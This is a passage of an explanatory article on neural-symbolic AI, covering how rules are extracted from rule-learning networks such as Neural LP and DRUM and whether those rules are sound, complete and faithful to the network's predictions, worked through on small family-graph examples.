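# Reading out the relations a neural network has learned, and whether neural-symbolic systems can be made interpretable

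## Relations, rules and the networks that learn them

Neural-symbolic AI, also written neurosymbolic AI, combines neural networks with explicit logic. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes on a number. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs, so what it has learned is stored in numbers that few people can interpret. Logic uses statements that a person can write down, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". In a neural-symbolic system, the network and the logic produce the output together.

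One attraction of combining neural and symbolic parts is interpretability. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard such systems as typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning stays within some limit of complexity and both parts attach the same meaning to the symbols they exchange. A mismatch in meaning is harder to spot than an overly long rule, and Marra and colleagues count it as one of the field's two major challenges, along with computational cost.

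### A small family graph

Christopher is the father of Victoria, and Victoria is the mother of Colin and Charlotte. A logician would record this as a handful of facts:

- *parent*(Christopher, Victoria)
- *parent*(Victoria, Colin)
- *parent*(Victoria, Charlotte)
- *female*(Victoria)

The four people are the entities. *Parent* and *female* are predicates, which are symbols with places for entities. *Parent* is binary because it has two places, and *female* is unary because it has one. Filling every place of a predicate with an entity makes a fact, and a finite set of facts is a dataset. The relation that *parent* names is the set of ordered pairs for which the predicate holds. In this family, the pairs are (Christopher, Victoria), (Victoria, Colin) and (Victoria, Charlotte). Order matters because Colin is not Victoria's parent. The predicate is only a label for this set, so a designer could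 have called it *p17* without changing any inference.

People call a collection of binary facts a knowledge graph because it can be drawn with the entities as dots and the facts as labelled arrows between them. Large knowledge graphs hold many thousands or millions of facts about films, companies, proteins and so on.

Rules derive new facts from old ones. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, use Datalog, a widely used rule language. A Datalog rule has a body, which lists the conditions, and a head, which states the conclusion. The grandparent rule looks like this:

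*parent*(x, y) ∧ *parent*(y, z) → *grandparent*(x, z)

The sign ∧ means "and", and x, y and z are variables. Applying the rule means finding a substitution, a choice of entity for each variable, that turns every condition in the body into a fact of the dataset. Substituting Christopher for x, Victoria for y and Colin for z works, because both *parent*(Christopher, Victoria) and *parent*(Victoria, Colin) are on the list. The head then gives a new fact, *grandparent*(Christopher, Colin). Replacing Colin with Charlotte gives *grandparent*(Christopher, Charlotte), and the rule yields no other facts about this family.

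Every variable in such a rule must occur in one of the predicates of its body, so that the conclusion always refers to specific entities. The body may also include a condition that two variables stand for different entities. Without this condition, a rule for siblings would imply that Colin is his own brother, since he shares a parent with himself.

Real knowledge graphs are incomplete. The list above leaves out Colin's father, James, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Colin has no father. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a graph that omits English from the languages Emmanuel Macron speaks. A fact missing from the graph should be treated as unknown rather than false. In knowledge graph completion, a program is given an incomplete graph and a candidate fact, and has to decide whether the fact belongs in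 the complete version.

The grandparent rule is true by definition, but most rules that a program could learn from data have exceptions. An example from Ławrynowicz and colleagues is that people speak the official language of the country they were born in, which is true of most people but not of those who grew up elsewhere. Rule learners therefore usually give each rule a confidence, a number that reflects how often its conclusion is true when its conditions are met.

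### Networks that complete a graph

In one of the two main designs, a network learns to complete a knowledge graph, and someone later reads its weights as rules. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced a standard example, Neural Logic Programming (Neural LP). It relies on a correspondence between rules and matrix multiplication, which the small family graph can illustrate.

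The relation *parent* can be represented as a square table of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for each person and a 1 wherever the row's person is a parent of the column's person. Colin is then a column of zeros with a single 1 in his own position. Multiplying the table by this column gives a column with a 1 at Victoria, Colin's parent. Multiplying the table by that result gives a 1 at Christopher, Victoria's parent, so two multiplications find Colin's grandparent, as the rule does.

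Neural LP learns which tables to multiply. For a question such as "who is a grandparent of Colin?", a recurrent network (one that works in steps and carries information forward) assigns a weight to every relation in the graph at each step. Training shifts the weights towards chains of relations that lead to correct answers. If nearly all the weight is on *parent* at both steps, the network appears to have learned the grandparent rule. Because the rule mentions no particular person, it also applies to families absent from the training data.

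Yang and colleagues tested this on real kinship data, which recorded 25 relationships among 104 members of the Alyawarra people of Central Australia. Using rules that chained at most two relations, Neural LP placed the right person among its top ten candidates for 90.2% of the test questions. An earlier rule learner, which alternated between proposing rules and tuning their confidences, did so for 59.2%.

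It is less obvious where to look for a rule in other networks for the same task. Morris and colleagues study graph neural networks, which give every node a list of numbers and repeatedly update it with weighted sums over the node's neighbours. To find any rules, researchers have to analyse the weights after training.

### Networks that supply the predicates

Graph completion starts from facts already expressed as symbols. In the other main design, a network produces the symbols from raw input such as an image. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) did this by adding neural predicates to a logic programming language. Rules can use a neural predicate like any other predicate, but a network computes the probability that it holds.

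Their running example is addition with handwritten digits. The system receives two images and has to give the sum of the digits they show. The programmer writes one rule: the sum of the images X and Y is Z if X shows the digit N, Y shows the digit M, and N + M = Z. A network has to learn the neural predicate *digit*, a relation between images and numbers.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 5, and the second image 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 3. Two combinations add up to 8. The program multiplies the probabilities within each combination and adds the products to get the probability that the sum is 8: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the correct sum is 8, training raises this probability by passing a correction back through the arithmetic to the network's weights. The training labels give only the sums, not the digit in each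 image.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. A concept extractor, usually a neural network, turns the input into concepts, which are the values of the neural predicates. An inference layer derives the label from the concepts. In the digit example the programmer wrote the inference layer, but some systems learn it too. Labels for the individual concepts are expensive to collect, so most of these systems train on the final labels alone.

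Designs differ in how much of the logic they keep after training. Some use the rules only during training, as a penalty on inconsistent outputs, and the network then answers without them. Marra and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the symbolic part explicit, because a user can then trace an answer back to the symbols that led to it.

Concept bottleneck models are closely related to the digit program. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define them as a composition of two functions, f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to a set of concepts that people have specified in advance, and f predicts the target from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, g estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f uses the ten values to grade the arthritis. These models differ from the digit program in that the second stage is usually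 a learned function, here a small neural network, rather than a rule, and the training data usually label the concepts as well as the target. The network is therefore trained directly on what counts as a bone spur, but *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists the cost of labelling every image with its concepts as a drawback of the method.

### Hinton's family trees

Long before either design, researchers hoped that a network could learn relations from examples and that a person could then look inside and recognise them. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of twelve people each, one Italian and one English, the latter including Christopher, Victoria, Colin and Charlotte. The trees are isomorphic, meaning that every English person has an Italian counterpart in the same position.

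The network took a person and a relationship as input and had to identify everyone who had that relationship to the person. Given Colin and *aunt*, it should switch on the output units for Margaret and Jennifer. It had 24 input units for the people, one each, and 12 for the relationships, such as *father*, *wife* and *niece*. This coding was deliberately uninformative, so the input for Colin was no more like the input for Charlotte than like the input for an Italian grandfather. The person units fed into one group of six hidden units (units that are neither input nor output), and the relationship units fed into another group of six. Two further hidden layers, of twelve and six units, led to 24 output units, one per person.

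The two trees yield 104 cases, each consisting of a person, a relationship and the full set of right answers. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, in 1,500 passes, and held back four. He did this twice, from different random starting weights. The network got all four held-back cases right in one run and three in the other.

Then he looked at the weights from the 24 people to the first six hidden units. Unit 1 mostly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one. Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Since most of the units did not encode nationality, an English person and their Italian counterpart had similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other.

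Hinton chose the names "nationality", "generation" and "branch" himself, after seeing which people activated each unit. The words appear nowhere in the inputs or outputs, and no training signal rewarded the network for having units of that kind. To avoid questions about whether a network really understands a word like "old", he suggested listing the people for whom the unit is active. On that view, a hidden unit stands for a set of people, and the English word is there for the reader's convenience.

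Some of the network's legibility was also deliberate. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), who reported the same network in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. Only weights that helped reduce the error stayed large. Hinton noticed that, as a side effect, two units sometimes learned the same function, each with weights half the size. He interpreted three of the six units. None of the six encoded a person's sex, which surprised him until he saw that the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman).

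Quinlan's *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (1990) used the same family trees to test FOIL, a purely symbolic program that searches for rules directly. Over 20 random splits, FOIL got 78 of 80 held-back cases right, against seven of eight for Hinton's network. Eight cases are too few to compare accuracy reliably. The difference in output is clearer, since FOIL returns rules over named predicates, while Hinton had to interpret his network's weights. Later work on linear relational embedding, which represents each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix acting on those vectors, also used the family trees.

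### Three questions about one system

People who call a neural-symbolic system interpretable may have any of three questions in mind: which rules the system follows, what its symbols mean, or what its hidden units represent. They can easily mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to all three.

Marconato and colleagues give an example that distinguishes the three. A car has to decide from a dashboard camera whether to stop. The concept extractor sets two predicates, *pedestrian* and *red_light*, and the inference layer contains the rule that the car stops exactly when at least one of them is true. The designers wrote this rule, so the question about rules has a complete answer before training begins. Suppose the network learns to set *red_light* to true for both red lights and pedestrians. The car still stops whenever it should, but when a child steps into the road while the light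 is green, the system's explanation for stopping is that the light was red. Marconato and colleagues call this failure a reasoning shortcut, and inspecting the rule and the car's record of correct stops would not reveal it.

Checking which images activate *red_light* might reveal the fault and show what the symbol responds to, but it would not explain the hidden units. The network might contain one unit for people and another for lamps, both feeding *red_light*, or no unit that matches either. Similarly, finding a hidden unit that responds cleanly to pedestrians would not show that the predicate *pedestrian* uses it.

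Hinton's network is the opposite case, since we have names for some of its hidden units but no rules. Knowing that unit 2 tracks generation does not explain how the network gets from Colin and *aunt* to Margaret and Jennifer. A rule for aunts could agree with the network on all 104 cases and still not describe it. The rule describes the network only if it is sound (it derives only facts that the network also predicts) and complete (it derives all of them) on every possible dataset, including new families.

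## Extracting rules from a network's weights

To compare a network with a set of rules, researchers first have to extract rules from the network. They have usually done this by looking for large weights. If a few weights dominate a sum, a rule that mentions only the inputs with those weights can approximate it.

### KBANN and its M-of-N rules

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) used a program called KBANN to turn a set of hand-written rules into a network before training. The network had a unit for each condition and each conclusion, with a large weight on the link wherever a conclusion depended on a condition. KBANN also added many links with small weights so that training could revise the rules. After training, a second program turned the network back into rules.

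This was easier than reading an arbitrary network because every unit already had a name. Towell and Shavlik assumed that training left the meaning of each unit more or less intact, so they could reuse the names. They also assumed that a unit is always fully on or fully off. Each unit then works like a rule that fires when its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold.

In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik describe a unit Z with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Their method groups similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average, which is 6.1 for inputs A, C and F and 1.1 for the other four. Any one of A, C and F together with all four other inputs totals 10.5, which is below the threshold, while any two of A, C and F total 12.2. The other four inputs therefore make no difference, and the unit reduces to the rule "if 2 of {A, C,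 F} then Z", which Towell and Shavlik call an M-of-N rule. An earlier method would have listed each sufficient set of inputs as a separate rule, and the number of sets to search doubles with every added input.

One of Towell and Shavlik's test problems was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Their method reduced a network of 3,000 links to a short table of rules that classified new examples about as well as the network. Several of these rules still contained weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik conceded that the table was "somewhat murky". They also warned that extracted rules can produce conclusions that the network does not, and fail to produce conclusions that it does, because many small discarded weights can add up.

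KBANN's rules have no variables. Each unit stands for a statement about one strand of DNA, so KBANN cannot express a rule that applies to everyone, such as "a parent's brother is an uncle." Neural LP handles variables through matrix multiplication.

### Neural LP step by step

Write M_parent and M_brother for Neural LP's tables of *parent* and *brother*, and v for Colin's column, as in the grandparent example. The rule

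*brother*(x, y) ∧ *parent*(y, z) → *uncle*(x, z)

then becomes the product M_brother · M_parent · v, multiplied from right to left.

The most direct way to learn such rules would be to give every possible body its own confidence and add up the results. But one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, taken from the public knowledge graph Freebase, has 237 relations, which makes 237² = 56,169 possible bodies of two conditions for every head. Yang and colleagues avoided listing them by swapping the sum and the product. At each step, Neural LP forms a weighted mixture of all the tables, and it then multiplies the mixtures:

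(a₂,₁M₁ + a₂,₂M₂ + …) · (a₁,₁M₁ + a₁,₂M₂ + …) · v

Here a₁,₂ is the weight of the second relation at step 1, and the weights at each step add up to 1. Two steps now need only 2 × 237 = 474 weights per head. The extraction algorithm multiplies out the brackets to recover all 56,169 bodies, each with a confidence equal to the product of its two weights.

A graph with just two relations, *parent* and *brother*, is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the head is *uncle*, and training has produced weights of 0.9 for *parent* and 0.1 for *brother* at step 1, and 0.2 for *parent* and 0.8 for *brother* at step 2. There are four paths:

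| Step 1 | Step 2 | Confidence | Body of the rule for *uncle*(x, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *parent*, 0.9 | *brother*, 0.8 | 0.72 | *brother*(x, y) ∧ *parent*(y, z) |
| *parent*, 0.9 | *parent*, 0.2 | 0.18 | *parent*(x, y) ∧ *parent*(y, z) |
| *brother*, 0.1 | *brother*, 0.8 | 0.08 | *brother*(x, y) ∧ *brother*(y, z) |
| *brother*, 0.1 | *parent*, 0.2 | 0.02 | *parent*(x, y) ∧ *brother*(y, z) |

*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, restates the algorithm with an explicit threshold and keeps only the rules whose confidence is above it. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the correct rule. A threshold of 0.1 also keeps the rule in the second row, which implies that every grandparent is an uncle.

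The network itself keeps the whole mixture of rules when it makes predictions. Suppose we add the fact that Arthur is Victoria's brother to the small family graph and ask for Colin's uncles. Arthur correctly ranks first, with a score of 0.72 from the first row, but the wrong rule in the second row still gives Christopher, Colin's grandfather, a score of 0.18. Yang and colleagues intended this, because they treat the weights as confidences in rules rather than as approximations of a yes-or-no choice.

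Useful rules vary in their number of conditions, so Neural LP has a second set of weights, which determine how much each step uses earlier results and how much each result contributes to the final answer. If the final answer were 90% the result of step 2 and 10% the result of step 1, the algorithm would multiply the four confidences in the table by 0.9. It would also return two rules with a single condition, one using *parent* with a confidence of 0.09 and one using *brother* with a confidence of 0.01.

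Yang and colleagues printed some of the rules that they recovered from the Freebase benchmark, after dividing each confidence by the highest one for the same head. The top rule for where a person married, at 1.00, was:

*nationality*(x, y) ∧ *contains*(y, z) → *marriage_location*(x, z)

As a Datalog rule, this would imply that people marry in every town in their country. It makes more sense as one factor in a ranking, since a person is more likely to have married in a town in their own country than in one abroad. The 1.00 means only that no other rule for this head had a higher weight.

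### Why wrong rules get high confidence

In the hand-worked example, the grandparent rule gets its confidence of 0.18 mostly from the weight of *parent* at step 1, which is high because the correct rule uses *parent* at that step. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) showed in *DRUM* that this is a general weakness of the method. Every confidence is a product of one weight per step, so the table of confidences has rank one, meaning that each row is a multiple of every other row, and most sets of rules do not fit such a table.

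An uncle, for instance, can be a parent's brother or an aunt's husband. To cover both cases, a two-step model needs weight on *parent* and *aunt* at step 1 and on *brother* and *husband* at step 2. If each weight is 0.5, all four combinations get a confidence of 0.25, including two wrong ones, a parent's husband and an aunt's brother. In Hinton's English family, both wrong combinations lead from Colin to his father James, who is the husband of Colin's mother Victoria and the brother of his aunt Jennifer. James therefore scores 0.5 as Colin's uncle, higher than Jennifer's husband Charles, a real uncle, who scores 0.25.

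Sadeghian and colleagues proved that any rule of the maximum length can be turned into any other by changing one condition at a time, passing only through rules with at least as much confidence as the weaker of the two. This is because replacing a condition with the heaviest one at the same step never lowers the product of the weights, so both rules lead to the same top rule. If a relation has exactly two correct rules, with three conditions each and none in common, the model must therefore also give substantial confidence to at least two incorrect rules.

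They found examples in Neural LP's output for a dataset of 3,007 people and 12 family relations. Its top rule for *son* was correct: the brother of someone's son is also their son. The second was

*brother*(x, y) → *son*(x, y)

which makes every brother a son. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute its high confidence to the condition *brother*, which it shares with the rule above it. The third rule was no better, since it required someone to be both a son and a mother.

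Their own system, DRUM, adds up several products, each with its own weights. One product can then hold *parent* and *brother* while another holds *aunt* and *husband*, without giving weight to mixtures such as *parent* and *husband*. With as many products as rules, the sum can represent any set of rules with any confidences. Training is not guaranteed to find that solution, but adding products improved accuracy on the family data. With up to three conditions per rule, Neural LP ranked the right person first for 80% of the test questions, while DRUM did so for 85% with one product and 91% with four.

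### Templates and logic gates

Another way to keep wrong combinations out is to put the weights on complete rules. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) does this with differentiable inductive logic programming. The older, purely symbolic form of inductive logic programming searches for rules that imply all the positive examples of a relation and none of the negative ones, so a single mislabelled example can defeat it. The differentiable version gradually adjusts weights instead, and it still performed reasonably with up to 20% of the training labels wrong.

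The user supplies templates that specify how many extra variables a rule may have and whether its body may use predicates the system has invented. The system generates every rule that fits a template, each with two conditions in its body. It defines each predicate by a pair of rules and gives a weight to every possible pair. It then applies all the pairs to the known facts for a fixed number of rounds and takes a weighted average of their conclusions. Training shifts the weight towards pairs whose conclusions match the examples. Once one pair has nearly all the weight, a person can read that pair as the predicate's definition.

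Evans and Grefenstette illustrate the task with even numbers. The only background facts are which number is zero and which number follows which. One solution is that zero is even and any number two above an even number is even. This definition refers to itself and needs a predicate for "two above" that is not in the data. Neural LP's chains cannot express this definition because they contain only relations already in the graph.

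Weighting pairs of rules takes a lot of memory. If two templates generate 100 rules each, a single predicate needs 10,000 weights. Evans and Grefenstette tried giving each rule its own weight instead, which used much less memory but worked far less well. Memory limits also restricted them to predicates with at most two arguments, and were one reason Sadeghian and colleagues could not run the system on large knowledge graphs. Sadeghian and colleagues add that the system needs negative examples, which are hard to find when a missing fact may be unknown rather than false. Evans and Grefenstette acknowledge that programs are harder to read when they are long and have many invented predicates.

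Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, instead designed network layers that gradually turn into logic gates. They represent true as 1 and false as −1. Each unit computes

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the setting δ determines the kind of gate. Suppose a unit has three inputs, each with a weight of 6. If δ is 1, β is 6 − 18 = −12. Three true inputs then give 18 − 12 = 6, which tanh turns into almost exactly 1. With one false input, the total is 6 − 12 = −6 and the output is almost exactly −1, so the unit is an AND gate. If δ is −1, β is +12 and a single true input is enough to make the output true, so the unit is an OR gate. A negative weight negates its input.

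During training, δ starts at 0 and moves slowly towards 1 or −1, because a strict gate from the start would pass too little of the training signal back to the layers below. After training, the program sets each weight to zero if doing so barely affects performance, picks a cut-off for the remaining weights, replaces each weight that passes it with 6 or −6, and prunes again. A layer of AND gates feeding an OR gate then corresponds exactly to a set of rules.

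On a task with symbolic input, where the correct rules had about 50 conditions on average, the extracted rules were 99% accurate. Images were much harder. Cingillioglu and Russo trained one version on 1,000 images covering four tasks, each with a yes-or-no answer, and tested it on shapes it had not seen. Extraction reduced its accuracy from 99% to 55%, which is close to guessing. With 5,000 training images, accuracy fell only from 99% to 92%. Rounding the weights can therefore destroy what a network has learned, even when the network is almost perfect. The image version also has to learn its predicates along with its rules, so a successful extraction yields conditions with names like *binary(Y,Z,6)*.

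### Rules that branch

Neural LP and DRUM can learn only chain rules, in which each condition shares a variable with the next. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) removes this restriction. It gives each rule a slot for every pair of variables, and each slot holds a weighted mixture of all the predicates. One predicate is always true, and choosing it amounts to leaving the slot empty. A rule can therefore branch or form a loop.

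Training often leaves the weight in a slot spread over several predicates, so it is not obvious how to turn the slot into a condition. The simplest method is to take the heaviest predicate. Johnson and colleagues also tried keeping the heaviest predicates up to a set share of the total weight and joining them with "or". They compared several methods and found that none worked best for all rules.

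When they kept the top 25% of the weight, they extracted this rule from the family data, where ∨ means "or":

*niece*(x, z) ∧ (*aunt*(y, x) ∨ *uncle*(y, x)) ∧ *brother*(y, z) → *niece*(x, y)

Under the extracted rule, x is a niece of y if y is an aunt or uncle of x, and y is also the brother of someone whose niece x is. The aunt-or-uncle condition covers every niece, but also every nephew. The other two conditions exclude the nephews, but they also exclude all the aunts, since an aunt is nobody's brother. Including *aunt* in the rule therefore has no effect. Johnson and colleagues interpret the rule as a compromise between one for uncles and one for aunts. The soft network may instead handle aunts reasonably well by adding up partial evidence, with the problem arising when its weights are forced into "and" and "or". The rule alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

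### Judging rules by eye

Most evidence that extracted rules are good comes from people reading them. In a small experiment, Sadeghian and colleagues gave two computer science students lists of rules from Neural LP and DRUM, sorted by confidence, without telling them which system had produced which list. The students had to find the first rule in each list that looked wrong. For *father*, Neural LP's list had two correct rules before the first error and DRUM's had five. For *sister*, the numbers were three and ten, and for *uncle* both lists had six.

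The test used only two students and three relations, and a rule can look right but be wrong. DRUM's top rule for *brother* makes a man the brother of anyone who shares an uncle with him, although they could be cousins. A bigger problem is that the students judged whether the rules are true of families, not whether they describe the network. The rule that brothers are sons is false of families, but it could still accurately describe a network that gives brothers a high score as sons. Deleting it would then make the list more sensible but a less accurate description of the network.

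The accuracy of extracted rules is only indirect evidence of how closely they match the network. On the family data, GLIDR's soft network ranked the right person first for 93.2% of the test questions and the extracted rules did so for 68.4%, so the two must have given different answers to at least about a quarter of the questions. Similar scores would not have shown that they agreed, because they could have made different mistakes. KBANN's promoter rules matched their network in accuracy, but this doesn't show that they gave the same answers. Nor does accuracy show that a rule from pix2rule agreed with its network, though the rule got 91% of 64 images right when run in a separate logic program.

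Researchers often claim that extracted rules approximate or explain a model, but they usually check the rules only by inspecting them, as Tena Cucala and colleagues observe. They instead compared the rules extracted from Neural LP directly with the network, and proved that the rules can derive facts the network does not predict and can miss facts it does predict.

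## Whether the extracted rules match the network

Neural LP outputs scores, while a rule either derives a fact or does not. To compare the two, Tena Cucala and colleagues treat the network as predicting a fact if its score is above a classification threshold. In the earlier example, Arthur scored 0.72 as Colin's uncle, and Colin's grandfather Christopher scored 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the network predicts that Arthur is Colin's uncle but not that Christopher is. The classification threshold is separate from the extraction threshold, which a rule's confidence must exceed for the algorithm to keep the rule.

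### Sound, complete and faithful

Write M(D) for the set of facts that the network predicts from a dataset D, and R(D) for the set of facts that the rules derive from D in one round, without using their own conclusions as new input. The sign ⊆ means "is a subset of". Tena Cucala and colleagues define three terms:

- The rules are sound if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every dataset D.
- The rules are complete if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every dataset D.
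- The rules are faithful if they are both sound and complete, so that R(D) = M(D) for every dataset D.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. An empty list of rules is sound for any network because it derives nothing, and a list that derives every possible fact is complete for any network.

The definitions are demanding because they cover every dataset, including families that nobody has recorded and invented ones with three members. Since there are infinitely many datasets, testing can refute soundness or completeness but cannot establish either. Establishing them requires a proof about the network's weights. Limiting the definitions to one round loses little for soundness, because Morris and colleagues proved that, for graph neural networks, a set of rules that is sound for one round remains sound when both the rules and the network run several times on their own output.

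The definitions concern only outputs, so rules can count as faithful even if the network reaches the same answers by different steps. Elsewhere in interpretability research, "faithful" means that an explanation reflects the model's actual computation, as Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) note in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*. They use the word in a third sense. Their criteria require a network to score statements that contradict a knowledge base below undecided ones, and undecided ones below those that follow from it. A network could meet these criteria even if no one had extracted any rules from it.

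### Plausible rules, accurate rules and true rules

A rule can seem right to a reader, match the network exactly, and still be false. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, extracted this one from a network trained on family data, with a confidence of 0.998:

*brother*(x, z) ∧ *uncle*(z, y) → *uncle*(x, y)

An uncle's brother can be the child's father, so the rule that an uncle's brother is also an uncle is false of any family in which a father has a brother. Most readers would probably still accept it. Wang and colleagues had modified the network so that extraction was provably faithful, so the network also applies this false rule. Conversely, the grandparent rule is true by definition but unsound for a network that never predicts grandparents.

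Some researchers use "sound" to mean that a rule agrees with the data. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) computes a rule's precision by dividing the number of substitutions that satisfy both body and head on the known facts by the number that satisfy the body. It then keeps the rules whose precision passes a "soundness filter". Suppose a dataset lists Christopher as Colin's grandparent but leaves out that he is also Charlotte's. The body of the grandparent rule matches twice and the head only once, so the rule's precision is 0.5. Precision depends on how complete the dataset is and would be the same whichever network the rule came from.

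Fidelity comes closer to faithfulness, but it is measured only on a sample. *RCProb* (2026), a method for extracting rules from collections of decision trees, defines it as the share of test cases on which the rules and the original model make the same prediction. High fidelity can mean very little when most answers are "no". For example, 100 people form 10,000 ordered pairs. If a network predicts *uncle* for 50 of them, an empty list of rules agrees with it on the other 9,950, for a fidelity of 99.5%. Even 100% fidelity doesn't show that the rules match the network on families unlike those in the sample.

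### When Neural LP's rules are sound

Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the rules extracted from Neural LP are sound whenever the extraction threshold is at least as high as the classification threshold. The proof assumes that no weight is negative, which is true of the standard implementation.

A fact's score is a sum, and each rule whose body matches the data adds at least its own confidence to it. The other contributions can only raise the total. So if a single matching rule has a confidence above the classification threshold, the score is also above it, and the network predicts whatever the rule derives.

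This argument fails with a lower extraction threshold. In the *uncle* example, an extraction threshold of 0.1 also produced the rule that every grandparent is an uncle. This rule implies that Christopher is Colin's uncle, which the network does not predict if its classification threshold is 0.5. Lowering the extraction threshold to see more of what a network has learned can therefore add rules that contradict its predictions.

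Yang and colleagues printed each rule's confidence relative to that of the top rule for the same head, so readers cannot tell from the printed values whether a rule is safely above the threshold. A rule printed with 1.00 might have had a raw confidence of 0.9 or 0.01.

### One path or two

Completeness is harder to get. Tena Cucala and colleagues constructed a Neural LP model that no Datalog program matches, whatever the extraction method. Their example uses abstract symbols, but it could describe a social network that suggests new contacts. The model gives a confidence of 0.5 to one rule and zero to all others:

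*knows*(x, y) ∧ *knows*(y, z) → *suggest*(x, z)

In the first dataset, Ann knows Ben and Ben knows Dan. Multiplying Dan's column by the table for *knows* twice gives a 1 at Ann. Her score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is below the classification threshold of 0.75, so the network outputs no suggestion.

The second dataset adds that Ann knows Cat and Cat knows Dan. The first multiplication now gives a 1 at both Ben and Cat. The second multiplication adds these 1s, because Ann knows both Ben and Cat, and gives a 2 at Ann. Her score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the network predicts *suggest*(Ann, Dan).

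Matrix multiplication counts the paths from Ann to Dan. A Datalog rule cannot count them, since it only checks whether its body matches at least once. With an extraction threshold of 0.75, the algorithm returns no rules for this model and misses the suggestion in the second dataset. With a threshold of 0.4, it returns the rule above, which makes the suggestion in both datasets.

A cleverer set of rules would not help. Suppose some Datalog program were faithful to the model. It would have to derive *suggest*(Ann, Dan) from the second dataset. Now replace Cat's name with Ben's throughout. The four facts collapse into the two facts of the first dataset, but every rule that matched before still matches, because nothing in plain Datalog stops two variables from both standing for Ben. The program would therefore derive *suggest*(Ann, Dan) from the first dataset as well, where the network predicts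 nothing. (A rule could mention Cat by name, but a program has finitely many rules, so one can always choose a name that it does not mention.)

The proof applies to Datalog without the optional condition that two variables stand for different entities. With that condition, a rule for this model is possible, as Wang and colleagues later showed for DRUM.

Neural LP's extraction algorithm also misses predictions that plain Datalog could express. Suppose being born in a country and living there each count towards citizenship with a confidence of 0.4. Someone who meets both conditions scores 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75, but neither rule reaches the threshold alone. A single rule with both conditions would cover the case, but the algorithm only considers chains. The algorithm can also lose a rule that the network always follows. Neural LP can apply a one-condition rule at any of its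 steps, and the algorithm checks the confidence for each step separately. If a rule has a confidence of 0.3 at each of three steps, its conclusions score 0.9, but the algorithm discards the rule because its confidence at each step is below the threshold.

### How much the rules miss

To see how much this matters in practice, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on 12 benchmark datasets. Four came from FB15K-237, the Freebase benchmark with 237 relations, four from NELL-995, whose facts a program collected from the web, and four from WN18RR, which records relations between word meanings. They set the two thresholds equal, which gives the longest list of rules that their theorem guarantees to be sound. They counted how many of the network's predictions on the test graph the rules could derive.

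The rules often recovered less than 3% of the network's predictions on FB15K-237 and NELL-995, and typically between 5% and 30% on WN18RR. The share fell quickly as the threshold rose. On the smallest FB15K-237 dataset, it was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.001 and 0.29% at 0.005. At 0.5, the rules recovered no predictions on any of the 12 datasets.

Tena Cucala and colleagues attribute the drop to how the algorithm computes confidences. For a rule with three conditions, the confidence is a product of seven weights, three for the relations and four for how the steps connect. Most of these weights are below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008, so few rules reach a threshold of 0.01. The network can still predict a fact by adding up many small contributions.

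Yang and colleagues designed Neural LP to rank answers, and a ranking needs no threshold. One could keep every rule with its exact confidence, multiply each confidence by the number of times the rule's body matches, and add up the results to get exactly the network's score. But the explanation is then a calculation over as many as 56,169 two-condition rules for each head on the full Freebase benchmark, and a reader could no longer tell from any one rule, read as an if-then statement, whether the network predicts its conclusion.

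Evidence from a different kind of rule learner suggests that the weights given to rules can matter more than the rules themselves. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) generated random rules for classifying rows of a table and trained only the weights used to add them up. The resulting classifier was more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested. A list of its rules without the weights would leave out nearly everything that training contributed.

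Their own system, FLARE, shows the weights as points. For one 27-year-old in an income dataset, the score starts at −1.13. It gains 1.79 points because she is not living in a family and loses 0.73 for her postgraduate degree. After all the other rules, the score is 2.85, so FLARE predicts an income of at most $50,000. The sum is easy to read in this form, although the published illustration leaves out 28 rules because their effects in this case are so minor. It is less clear whether this would work as well for chains of relations, where the sum also depends on the number of paths.

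### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

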